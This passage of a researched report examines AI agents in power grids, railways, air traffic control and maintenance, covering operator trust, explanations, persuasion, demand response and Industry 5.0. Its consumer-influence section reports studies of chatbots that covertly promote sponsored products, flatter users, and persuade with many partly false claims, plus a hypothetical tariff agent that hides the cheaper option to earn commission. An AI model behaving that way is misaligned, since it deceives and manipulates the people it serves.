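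Greater acceptance is useful only if the advice is good. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence operators' trust and acceptance regardless of how reliable the systems are. In the calculation above, personalisation might raise the share of right advice that operators accept and lower the share of wrong advice that they correct.

### Do explanations help?

The same study in Italy and Sweden tested explanations by showing controllers advice in one of three forms: a line with the suggested heading, the line with a diagram of possible conflicts, or the line and diagram with a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Adding information had no significant overall effect on how favourably controllers responded. Responses tended to be less favourable with more information, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

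Westin and colleagues think the extra detail helped controllers see when the advice differed from their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, controllers who preferred a distance close to the program's typically left the program's distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles. On this reading, the explanations worked because they helped controllers make an informed choice, even though they did not make them agree more with the advice.

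An explanation can also make people accept advice they should reject. In their earlier paper, Westin and colleagues cite research showing that well-designed explanations can increase trust and acceptance but also hide the automation's errors. A fluent explanation for a wrong action may reassure an operator who would otherwise have checked it. None of the controller experiments described here measured how often this happens. Measuring it would require giving people wrong advice both with and without an explanation.

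A display that exposes the underlying data may help more than a written justification. In another simulation at Delft University of Technology, 16 students and staff judged automated advice that could be wrong because of faulty aircraft position data. According to an unsigned, second-hand summary online, *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*, a more transparent display helped people detect errors but could also lead them to override correct advice, which would offset some of the benefit.

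The right amount of explanation may depend on the controller's experience. Cartocci (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, studied how expertise affects controllers' workload, acceptance and willingness to use explainable AI tools. Less experienced participants perceived a greater impact than experts. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, held workshops with expert controllers to learn what they would accept, including how much to delegate, when tasks should pass between controller and software, and how selective explanations should be. Their design gives controllers short reasons they can act on. Acceptance ratings and workshops cannot show whether people catch more errors.

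Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence shows how greater transparency affects response time, workload or situation awareness (knowing a system's current state, what it means and what is likely to happen next). They argue that simple explanations often rely on blind trust, and that operators should be able to explore the system's behaviour for themselves. A power grid engineer, for example, could ask what would happen if a neighbouring line failed, instead of only reading why the software chose an action.

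### Confidence, first judgements and several options

Stated confidence could help operators decide which recommendations to check. Suppose the agent from the earlier example marks 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and 40 of its 50 errors are among them. The operator accepts the other 900, of which 890 are right, and carefully checks the uncertain cases, getting 90 of them right. Together, the operator and agent are right 98% of the time. But if only five errors are among the uncertain cases, as expected by chance, they are right 94.5% of the time, slightly less than the agent's 95% alone.

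The benefit therefore depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong. That is hardest to ensure under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those the agent was trained or tested in. Grid researchers have proposed an assistant that warns engineers in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that they have time to take over. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) list an alarm function as part of its grid assistant, but such designs still need to be tested with operators.

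Asking for the operator's judgement first should reduce anchoring, because the operator has to look at the problem before seeing the software's answer. The railway design in which software checks a dispatcher's own plan would allow this. But an engineer with six minutes to decide may not have time to form an independent plan and then compare it with the software's. It is also uncertain how much a first judgement protects against anchoring. Westin's experiment did not test this, because the controllers made their original decisions weeks before they saw the advice.

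An agent that offers several options lets the operator compare them. AI4REALNET is further developing a prototype assistant that shows a panel of recommendations beside alerts, a timeline and a view of the network. In its power-grid example, the operator can change the connections at a substation or reduce a generator's output by 3 MW, and the assistant gives figures for the effect of each. Comparing the options might help the operator notice a drawback they would miss with a single recommendation. The comparison helps less when every option is based on the same outdated data, and the operator may still pay too much attention to the first option on the list.

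### Learning from each other

AI4REALNET's more ambitious proposal is *co-learning*, in which operators and software adapt to each other over time. An assistant recommends an action, the operator accepts or changes it, and the software uses that response to improve later advice. The operator sees the results and learns where the software is reliable. Mussi and colleagues also suggest that the software could show operators patterns in their own decisions to make them aware of their habits and biases.

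An agent that learns from operators' decisions also needs to learn from what happened on the network. If operators tend to approve wrong advice under pressure, an agent that treats approval as proof of quality will learn to repeat the error. Rejections can also be misleading. In Westin's study, controllers rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions, all of which were workable. Asking operators why they rejected advice would help distinguish safety problems from personal preferences, though it would add to their work.

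The project has built tools for testing these ideas but has so far reported little about how operators perform. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a European Commission summary of the project's work from October 2024 to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios, 62 performance indicators and methods for measuring trust and workload. It reports that one type of software agent outperformed others, but gives no error rates for people using the assistant.

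Mussi and colleagues also want future assistants to estimate an operator's stress from physiological data and adapt the information and tasks accordingly. They describe this as a way to make assistants seem friendlier without the operator consciously noticing. Reducing the load on a stressed operator could prevent mistakes. But the operator may also trust an assistant more because it seems friendlier, even if its advice is no more accurate.

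## How do agents influence the people whom infrastructure serves?

Few customers or passengers can see the state of the grid or railway they use, yet the system has to accommodate their decisions, such as when to charge a car, which road to take home or whether to leave before a storm. One household charging a car hardly affects a power grid, but if a hundred thousand households start charging at six in the evening, the operator may have to start another power station.

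When a driver plugs in her electric car at 6 pm, a chatbot could persuade her to wait until midnight, or agree with her when she says that charging now does no harm. Her charging app could list "start at midnight" first, or select it in advance. She could also let an agent choose the time every night. Researchers have studied each kind of influence. The evidence on defaults and automation comes from real electricity customers, while the experiments on conversation deal mostly with politics, shopping and personal quarrels.

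### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

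The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. Then 43 of the debaters received about eight hours of coaching, which included seeing what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI systems by 4.1 points.

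The AI lost its advantage over the debaters only when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as they did. It normally answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average. The restricted version also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

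The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision.

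The policy results probably apply best to public arguments about infrastructure, such as whether to support a new power line. For everyday energy use, it matters a great deal that the persuasive effect fades, because a driver who agrees to charge at night has to keep doing it. The fading protects people less when one conversation ends in a lasting commitment, since a customer who signs a two-year contract is still bound by it afterward. The results are weak evidence about emergencies, because the participants were paid volunteers with time to talk to a stranger, and someone deciding whether to evacuate may have neither the time nor the patience for a 14-minute conversation.

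### Steering a purchase

An agent that recommends electricity tariffs may earn more from some tariffs than from others. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this kind of conflict of interest with books. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

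| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that moved sponsored books up | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

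The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Ranking alone had little effect here, and the large increase came when the chatbot argued for particular books. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made it less persuasive but harder to detect.

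It is hard to say whether a tariff agent would have more or less influence than this. Customers can check its recommendation by comparing what each tariff would cost them, which they can't do with a matter of taste. But that takes effort and requires them to forecast their own consumption, and many people would rather leave this to the agent.

### Agreement with the user

A chatbot can also influence people by approving of what they already want to do. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given posts from an online forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

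Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how sycophancy affects users. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one more willing to challenge them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants read a reply to an imagined conflict. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more. Telling them that a reply came from an AI instead of a person did not weaken its effect.

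These experiments measured intentions in personal disputes, where there is often no fact to check. An agent asked whether a road is closed can look up the answer. A resident who asks whether his decision to ignore an evacuation order is reasonable wants approval, so he is closer to the people in the experiments. A sycophantic reply could make him more committed to that decision, but Cheng and colleagues did not test choices involving physical danger.

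Evidence from ordinary use suggests that serious cases are rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. It measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. A Claude model classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its classifications against human ratings.

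The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, for example because they acted on it. In another 0.018%, they seemed to have taken actions that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

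Sharma and colleagues do not report separate rates for energy, travel or emergencies. Choosing a charging time is mostly a technical matter, so the low rate for software may be a better guide there than the rate for relationships. But deciding whether to leave a sick relative at home during a power cut is much more personal.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. From this and Cheng's results, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that interactions people find helpful can still weaken their independent judgement. A utility that judged its customer agent by satisfaction scores could therefore reward behaviour that weakens customers' judgement.

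### When household choices become part of grid control

Demand response means reducing or shifting electricity use when the grid is under strain, usually in return for a lower price or a payment. Utilities want it because they otherwise have to build power stations to meet the highest peaks in demand, and some of those stations may run only a few days a year, according to *Long-Term Effects of Time-of-Day Pricing Experiments*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

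Defaults can affect who takes part in an electricity pricing plan. In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) analysed a large randomised trial of prices that vary with the time of day. One group of customers could sign up for these prices, while another was enrolled automatically and could leave by phone or online. Many more customers took part when enrolment was automatic. According to the published version, *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (2021), more than 70% of the sample were passive customers, who stayed on the plan but would not have signed up themselves. These customers still used less electricity when prices were high.

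Automation goes further by making the change for the customer. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied 2,133 Ontario homes that already had Ecobee smart thermostats. In August 2019 the company encouraged a random 1,319 of them to turn on a feature that responds to electricity prices. Most of these customers did, according to Resources' *Savings versus Comfort*, a plain-language account of the experiment. The feature cools a home while electricity is cheap and lets it get warmer when the price rises. If a household has set 72°F for the afternoon, the thermostat may aim for 73 to 76°F instead. Customers can choose how aggressively it does this on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 as the default.

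Between 11 am and 5 pm, the feature cut the air conditioner's running time by about 44 minutes, or 88%. Homes were on average 0.20 to 0.25 degrees further from their owners' preferred temperature. Customers sometimes overrode the thermostat, but not often enough to cancel the savings, and the researchers found no sign that people later abandoned the feature. Each household saved only C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day. Blonz and colleagues estimate that a programme giving thermostats to 100,000 households would lower demand by 8 to 11 megawatts on an average summer afternoon, about a quarter of the capacity of a small peaking plant.

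The thermostat owners in this experiment had volunteered to share their data, so other households might behave differently. Other trials give mixed results. In *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology*, households with smart thermostats and price information cut peak consumption by up to 48%, but shifted much of that use to cheaper hours. That helps the grid unless so many devices switch on together that they create a new peak. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) found little evidence that smart thermostats saved energy over 18 months. Blonz and colleagues point out that the customers in that study paid the same price at all hours and often overrode their thermostats. Smart thermostats may therefore be more useful for moving consumption away from expensive hours than for reducing the total.

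Once a grid operator relies on such responses, household choices become part of a control loop. The price serves as the control signal, and thermostats and car chargers respond to it, although their owners can refuse. The operator also needs customers to receive accurate information, because a false price can change demand as effectively as a real one.

*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) simulated what might happen in London if false discount messages led people to shift electricity use into the evening peak. In the model, overloaded lines disconnected and parts of the city lost power. The extent of the blackout depended heavily on the lines' spare capacity. In one scenario, 35.4% of consumers lost power when the lines could carry 10% more than their usual peak, compared with 5.9% at 15% more and 1.4% at 20% more.

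The weakest part of the study is its estimate of how people would respond. The researchers asked 5,124 people how likely they would be to act on such a message and pass it on, and acknowledge that survey answers may not match real behaviour. Depending on how those answers were interpreted, the simulated blackouts affected anywhere from 5.6% to 100% of residents. The study shows how false messages could cause a blackout in a heavily loaded grid, but not how likely that is. A customer agent that repeated a wrong price to many households could cause the same kind of shift without any attacker. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* extends the concern to false messages that change drivers' routes.

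### When does help become manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example through deception or false urgency. Telling the driver that electricity will cost half as much after midnight gives her a reason she can weigh. Falsely claiming that the offer expires in two minutes pressures her into deciding before she can think. EU law bans some manipulative AI, but a legal practice can still treat customers badly.

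People can let an agent decide for them without being manipulated. Sharma and colleagues argue that deferring to an AI is harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, judgements that are not really theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. Losing a skill can also be harmless, as in their example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, the driver loses nothing important when an agent chooses her charging time, provided she knows roughly what it does and the car is ready when she needs it.

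An agent's influence also depends on whose goal it serves. Suppose tariff A would cost a customer £1,150 a year and tariff B £1,190, but the company behind the agent earns a £60 commission on B. An agent that minimises the customer's cost picks A. If it subtracts the commission from the cost, B scores £1,130, so the agent picks B and the customer pays £40 more. The agent can do this without lying, by praising B's fixed price and leaving out the cheaper option. Salvi's results suggest that a "Sponsored" label would not protect the customer enough, so it is safer to keep the commission out of the ranking.

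A grid operator's goal can conflict with a customer's too. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. In Ontario, the extra discomfort fell mainly on households that were usually at home during the day. The average increase was small, but an average may not show the effect on someone who is ill or very old and tolerates heat badly.

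The case for automated defaults is nonetheless strong where the stakes are low. Few people would watch electricity prices all day to save 25 cents. A flat price is also a default, and it gives customers no reason to avoid the hours when electricity is most expensive to supply. About two-thirds of the Ontario households saved energy with no increase in discomfort, and anyone who felt too warm could change the temperature at once.

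The main objection concerns consent. The passive customers in Fowlie's trial would not have chosen the plan themselves, so the company largely decided for them by setting the default. Supporters can reply that those customers were free to leave and did not, though people also stay with plans they have forgotten about or never understood. Customers in the study by Blonz and colleagues sometimes overrode the thermostat, which supports a better reply because it suggests that they noticed it and could act. But overriding it on one hot afternoon is different from knowingly agreeing to the whole arrangement.

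Salvi's experiment also tested consent more directly. Participants first chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and 30% to 39% kept the book, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, so most people who had kept their book did so again. An electricity supplier could similarly show customers what the automation had changed and saved after their first summer, and ask whether to continue.

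This works for a thermostat because the customer can undo the setting and loses little in the meantime. But if an agent delays charging a car and the driver can't get to hospital that night, changing the setting the next morning is too late. An agent that makes such choices should ask customers in advance which needs it must not override, such as a minimum battery charge, and meet them however high the price of electricity goes.

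Good intentions alone do not make an agent's methods acceptable. For example, an agent might exaggerate a flood warning to make a reluctant resident leave. He might be safer for leaving, but the agent would still be manipulating him, and if the water stopped well short of his home, he would have a reason to ignore the next warning.

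## What do human-centred industrial frameworks ask for?

Companies designed most of the working systems described so far to save energy, materials or labour. Human-centred frameworks start from what a system should do for the people who will work alongside it. The best known in Europe is Industry 5.0, which Maija Breque, Lars De Nul and Athanasios Petridis set out in a European Commission policy paper, *Industry 5.0* (2021). The paper deals mainly with factories. Language-model agents barely existed at the time, so applying the framework to them takes some interpretation.

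### Industry 5.0 and its relatives

Industry 4.0 is a German term from 2011 for a fourth industrial revolution, in which sensors, connected machines and data analysis make production more efficient and flexible. The original idea also included social fairness and sustainability. According to the European Commission, those goals received less attention over the next ten years as the focus shifted to digitalisation and efficiency.

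The Commission presents Industry 5.0 as a complement to Industry 4.0, not its successor. It keeps the technology and adds three aims. *Human-centricity* puts workers' needs and interests at the centre of production. *Sustainability* means using less energy and material and producing less waste. *Resilience* means that industry can withstand disruption and keep supporting critical infrastructure in a crisis. The paper has no legal force, and other EU legislation sets the binding duties of human oversight.

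Resilience often costs money. The Commission notes that a cheap supply chain may have a single point of failure, and that the most efficient factory may be too rigid to keep running when something unexpected happens. Similarly, a company that replaces its planners with an agent saves their salaries but loses its manual fallback.

Japan has a broader programme called Society 5.0. Keidanren, the country's main business federation, proposed it in 2016, and the government has promoted it since. The name presents it as the fifth stage of society, after hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information, in which physical and virtual spaces are combined. Society 5.0 covers healthcare and everyday life as well as industry, and its stated purpose is to benefit each citizen. It is therefore more relevant to passengers and electricity customers than Industry 5.0 is.

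The Commission also draws on "Operator 4.0", a set of eight types of future worker that Romero, Stahre and colleagues described in 2016. Each type pairs a worker with a technology, such as an exoskeleton (a wearable frame that supports the body) or a collaborative robot. The "smarter operator", who has an intelligent personal assistant, and the "analytical operator", who uses big-data analysis, are the closest to a modern control room. In all eight, the technology extends what the worker can do instead of replacing the worker. Later writing on "Operator 5.0" puts more weight on resilience, both of the worker and of people and machines working together in abnormal conditions.

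### A maintenance agent at the waterworks

Suppose the waterworks from the earlier example lets a language-model agent schedule its maintenance. The agent reads the pumps' histories, orders parts, decides which pump to service next and assigns a technician.

The Commission expects machines to take over many simple and repetitive tasks, but it doesn't list the tasks that must stay with people. Here the agent could reasonably collect readings, check the stock of parts and draft the plan. A person should decide whether to postpone work on safety equipment or leave the pumping station without a backup, because those decisions involve weighing money against other people's safety.

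The Commission also wants technology to adapt to the worker. The agent might give a new technician step-by-step instructions and an experienced one only the fault and the pump's history. It should also avoid assigning a 7 am job to someone who was called out at 2 am.

Adaptation alone could still leave technicians following orders. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) argue that telling workers how uncertain a system is helps only if they have the authority to act on that information. They also want explanations that workers can use. "Lower the bench" is more helpful than the name of the variable that raised a fatigue score. The European Commission considers a basic understanding of AI a first requirement for staying in control of it. A maintenance planner also needs enough practice to plan a week without the agent.

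Finally, the Commission wants workers closely involved in designing and introducing new technology. It cites Factory2Fit, an EU-funded project that built a virtual factory where workers could test and develop ideas. The Commission reports early signs of gains in productivity and well-being but gives no figures. Technicians at the waterworks may know things missing from the agent's data, for instance that one pump's vibration sensor is unreliable after heavy rain.

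The European Commission's *ERA Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation* (2024) includes six groups of technologies that could support these aims, drawn from discussions with European technology leaders in 2020. The maintenance uses in the table are illustrative.

| Group of technologies | Possible use in maintenance |
|---|---|
| Recognition of speech and gestures, prediction of intentions | A technician with both hands in a pump reports a fault by voice |
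| Tracking of mental and physical strain | The agent moves a heavy job when a technician is exhausted |
| Collaborative robots | A robot holds a pump cover while a technician replaces the seal |
| Augmented and virtual reality | A trainee practises a repair on a virtual pump |
| Support for physical abilities | An exoskeleton makes lifting easier |
| Support for mental abilities, including decision support | The agent compares several plans and the planner chooses one |

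The scheduling agent belongs in the last group as long as the planner makes the choice. If the agent issues work orders itself, the list offers little guidance, because it doesn't cover how much authority a system should have. The roadmap's longer list of technologies comes closer to covering this, since it includes automation that adapts to the situation and displays that show how reliable a system is.

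To use the framework in a contract or an inspection, the waterworks would have to turn the framework's aims into requirements that someone can check. One possible set follows.

| Aim | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that stay with people | The agent cannot postpone a safety inspection without a named person's approval | Try it in a test copy of the system; the command should fail |
| Adaptation to the worker | Every schedule respects rest periods and qualifications | Compare three months of schedules with the rules |
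| Agency | Technicians can ask for a reason, refuse a job and get an answer from a person | Review the refusals, the response times and any effect on performance ratings |
| Skill | Planners regularly draw up a full week's plan without the agent | Record how long it takes and which urgent jobs they miss |
| A say in the design | Technicians review the scheduling rules before launch and after each major change | Look for changes they requested and what became of them |
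| Resilience | Urgent maintenance continues when the agent is off | Switch it off for a day |
| Sustainability | The plan accounts for electricity and discarded parts | Compare annual totals with those from before the agent |

An inspector could find that the agent meets the requirement on rest periods but fails the one on skill, which is more useful than a general verdict that it is "human-centric".

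### What companies and researchers do in practice

Manufacturers more often invite suggestions from employees than share decisions with them. In a company survey that the European Commission used for the roadmap, 52.4% of 147 respondents had a suggestion scheme. Just over 40% involved employees to a significant degree before adopting new technology or changing a process. Only about a quarter largely let employees take part directly in decisions.

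The survey also asked 77 companies which human-centric aspects they had considered when buying technology. The most common were worker safety, ergonomics or well-being (88%) and "automating tasks and creating efficiency" (82%). Only 40% had considered ethical aspects, which included keeping people in control of decisions. The sample is small, and the companies were reporting on themselves. Efficiency is also an odd thing to count as human-centric, since a company could select it for a system that replaces its workers.

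Researchers have developed many of the parts of a human-centred system but have rarely combined them. Pereira and colleagues reviewed 39 papers and found no validated industrial system that measures a worker's condition live, adjusts the schedule accordingly and lets the worker respond. One project predicted the physical fatigue of 43 factory workers from wearable sensors, but its dashboard could not change their tasks in response. Another controller adjusts workflows and accepts human overrides but has no information about the worker's condition. A third system used video of one worker to identify strenuous tasks and assign them to robots. This reduced ergonomic stress by 13%, but the workstation was redesigned only once and did not adjust from day to day. The review covered only published research, so companies may have private systems that do more.

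Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on human-centred work with AI and related technology, 87 of which addressed psychological and social outcomes for workers. A paper can discuss stress without measuring whether a system raised or lowered it, so at most 87 measured such outcomes. Only 14 of the 120 dealt with who has the authority to decide, and only four with how to divide tasks between people and AI, although an operator has to settle both questions first when it introduces an agent.

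Of the 76 papers on Industry 5.0, 54 proposed conceptual frameworks and eight developed measurement scales. None of those scales both measured how human-centric a whole company is and linked the result to productivity. Pereira and colleagues also cite 2025 reviews that found too little attention to workers' autonomy, trust, motivation and stress. This seems to conflict with Espinal Maya's count of 87, but the reviews selected their papers differently, and a topic can appear in many papers without being studied much in any of them.

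### Can anyone measure the aims, and what if they conflict?

If a framework has no measures, almost any company can claim success. The European Commission's roadmap lists human-centric goals, but the Commission acknowledges that none of the documents behind the list gives a precise definition or a way to measure the effects. In March 2026 the Commission presented a prototype tool for assessing organisations against the three aims. Espinal Maya proposes an index of 36 questions, which still needs testing in workplaces.

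Espinal Maya defines a workplace design as human-centric only if each part of it increases the productivity that workers gain from AI. A rest rule that made technicians healthier but no more productive would not count. The Commission's idea of human-centricity is wider and better suited to safety, because some protections are worth having even if they don't raise productivity.

Supporters of human-centred frameworks often argue that adopting them will be profitable. *Human-Centric Manufacturing* (2026), from the European factory research association EFFRA, presents human-centricity as a source of competitiveness. In Espinal Maya's mathematical model, this is true only when enough of the workforce's skills are ones that AI can enhance. Below that threshold, a company has to choose between the human-centric design and the most profitable one.

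The three aims can also conflict. Suppose a pump overhaul takes ten hours of work. The maintenance agent can schedule it for one night, from 8 pm to 6 am, or for two day shifts, from 8 am on Monday to 10 am on Tuesday. While the pump is out of service, the standby pump runs, uses an extra 15 kWh an hour and has no backup.

night: 10 hours without a backup, 10 × 15 = 150 kWh extra

two day shifts: 26 hours without a backup, 26 × 15 = 390 kWh extra

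Doing the job at night rather than during the day is better for resilience and sustainability but worse for the technicians. Industry 5.0 has no rule for how many hours without a backup are acceptable to spare technicians a night's work, and no general framework could set that figure for every plant. But the people at this plant can set their own rules, for example by allowing at most 12 hours without a backup and giving technicians the day off after a night job. They should do so before the agent starts work. Otherwise the agent will settle the conflict by whatever priorities its instructions happen to imply.

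### When does sensing become surveillance?

An agent can adapt to a tired worker only if it can detect that the worker is tired. The European Commission suggested in 2021 that wearable devices could alert workers and their doctors to serious physical or mental conditions, but insisted that new technology must not undermine privacy and autonomy. Both goals are hard to meet once an employer has the data. Data from a wristband meant to prevent exhaustion can also show a manager who works slowest, or lead the agent to give someone fewer overtime shifts.

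Pereira and colleagues recognise that monitoring without transparency can make workers fear for their privacy and their jobs. They propose consulting workers before a system goes into use and letting them override its decisions before these take effect. They also call monitoring strain a "mandatory" capability under the Commission's roadmap, but the roadmap only lists it among technologies that could help and imposes no duty on anyone.

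The sensors also have technical limits. In the study of 43 factory workers, models trained on one demographic group performed much worse on others, so an agent might protect some technicians but misjudge the rest. A 2025 review that Pereira and colleagues cite found no reliable method for measuring mental workload across different workplaces.

The waterworks could avoid much of this by using information it already has. Hours worked, night call-outs and the weight of the parts are enough to prevent the worst schedules, and technicians can report when they are too tired for a job. Body sensors would be justified only if they caught dangerous fatigue that these simpler methods missed, and if workers controlled the readings.

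### What about the public and rare disasters?

A maintenance plan can be fair to every technician and still leave the same neighbourhood with low water pressure month after month, and the residents have no part in the design sessions. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* that agents working with little human oversight can shape people's behaviour and shift authority on a large scale. Industry 5.0 does little to address this because its practical advice is mostly about employees, and the Commission's roadmap focuses on manufacturing, particularly the factory floor.

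The Commission's aims for Industry 5.0 include the prosperity of society as a whole and resilience, which explicitly covers support for critical infrastructure. But neither aim sets an acceptable probability of a disaster or calls for evidence that an agent stays below it. A worker-friendly agent that caused one chemical leak in ten years could do well on every human-centric measure. Industry 5.0 is therefore best used alongside safety engineering, and an infrastructure operator would need to add requirements for the public, such as a limit on how often planned work may reduce any one district's supply.

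### Agents that design the workflow

In the waterworks example, people still decide how maintenance is organised. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) describes factories where agents would take over much of that job too. Zhang defines agent manufacturing as a system coordinated mainly by the reasoning of agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. These agents would accept goals in ordinary language, plan far ahead, use software and machines, negotiate with one another and remember earlier work. People must be able to override the agents, receive difficult cases from them and audit their decisions.

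Zhang gives the example of an order for medical device housings. One agent proposes a design, and an engineer approves it. Other agents find that the best press is busy and split a job between two machines. When a dimension starts to drift during production, a quality agent identifies an unstable mould temperature after recent work on a chiller as a possible cause, and sends a maintenance agent a request to check. Supervisors set the goals, approve actions above a certain level of risk and review decisions afterwards.

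Zhang acknowledges that no factory works like this yet. In a survey Zhang cites, 75% of comparable industrial systems were between laboratory validation and demonstration in realistic conditions, and only 9.1% had evidence related to deployment.

Zhang argues that Agent Manufacturing is compatible with Industry 5.0 because the first describes how factories are changing and the second sets out what they should be for. A description cannot contradict a value, but Zhang's own comparison puts people in charge of coordination under Industry 5.0 and agents in charge under Agent Manufacturing. A factory could also meet all of Zhang's conditions without giving workers a say in the design, preserving their skills or improving their working day.

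The effect on jobs intensifies the conflict. Planners, schedulers and process engineers do the coordinating work that Zhang expects agents to take over. In earlier waves of automation, people who lost manual work moved into jobs like these, but Zhang sees no obvious next set of jobs in manufacturing. The remaining role is governing the agents. Zhang wants people to keep it "for reasons of accountability, not capability", but leaves open how a process engineer would learn to do it.

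At the waterworks, a planner who has scheduled repairs for years can probably spot a bad plan, but a successor who has only ever approved the agent's plans may not. The successor would then be responsible for plans they don't know enough to judge. How well people supervise work they no longer do is an empirical question, but the two proposals would fit together better if Zhang's conditions included two of the requirements above, that workers review changes to the workflow before they take effect and that planners regularly do the job without the agent.

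## How reliable must an agent be, and can tests show it?

Industry 5.0 sets no acceptable probability of a disaster. Safety engineers have long had to set one, and many use IEC 61508, an international standard for *functional safety*, the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective functions working when needed. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* explains that the standard defines safety in terms of risk, so a plant can be unsafe even if it has never had an accident.

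### How engineers set a target

This standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *tolerable risk* as the level that people accept in a given context, considering the current state of the art. Both definitions also appear in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Neither document gives a figure for tolerable risk in a particular industry. A rule from French railways requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Under this rule, a company that hands an operator's work to an agent would have to find out how often the operator made dangerous mistakes.

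Before setting targets, engineers look for hazards, or potential sources of harm. In one common method, a team applies a list of guide words to each flow or command in the plant. The list from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, includes "more", "late" and "other than". In the earlier example of the overloaded power line, "late" would mean that the order reaches the power station after 14:08, and "other than" would mean that it reaches the wrong power station. A team can work through all 12 settings of a learned controller like the one in Luo's building trials, but nobody can list every action that a language-model agent with general-purpose tools might take "other than" the intended one.

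The team then works out how much protection each hazard needs. For example, a company that uses an agent to fill a chemical tank might tolerate one harmful overflow every 10,000 years but expect the agent to overfill the tank once every five years.

allowed failures of the protection = (1 / 10,000) ÷ (1 / 5) = 1 in 2,000

Separate equipment that stops the filling may therefore fail at most once in every 2,000 times the tank needs it. IEC 61508 groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for protection that acts at most once a year and another for protection that acts more often or all the time.

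| Level | Acts at most once a year: dangerous failures | Acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 demands | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 demands | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
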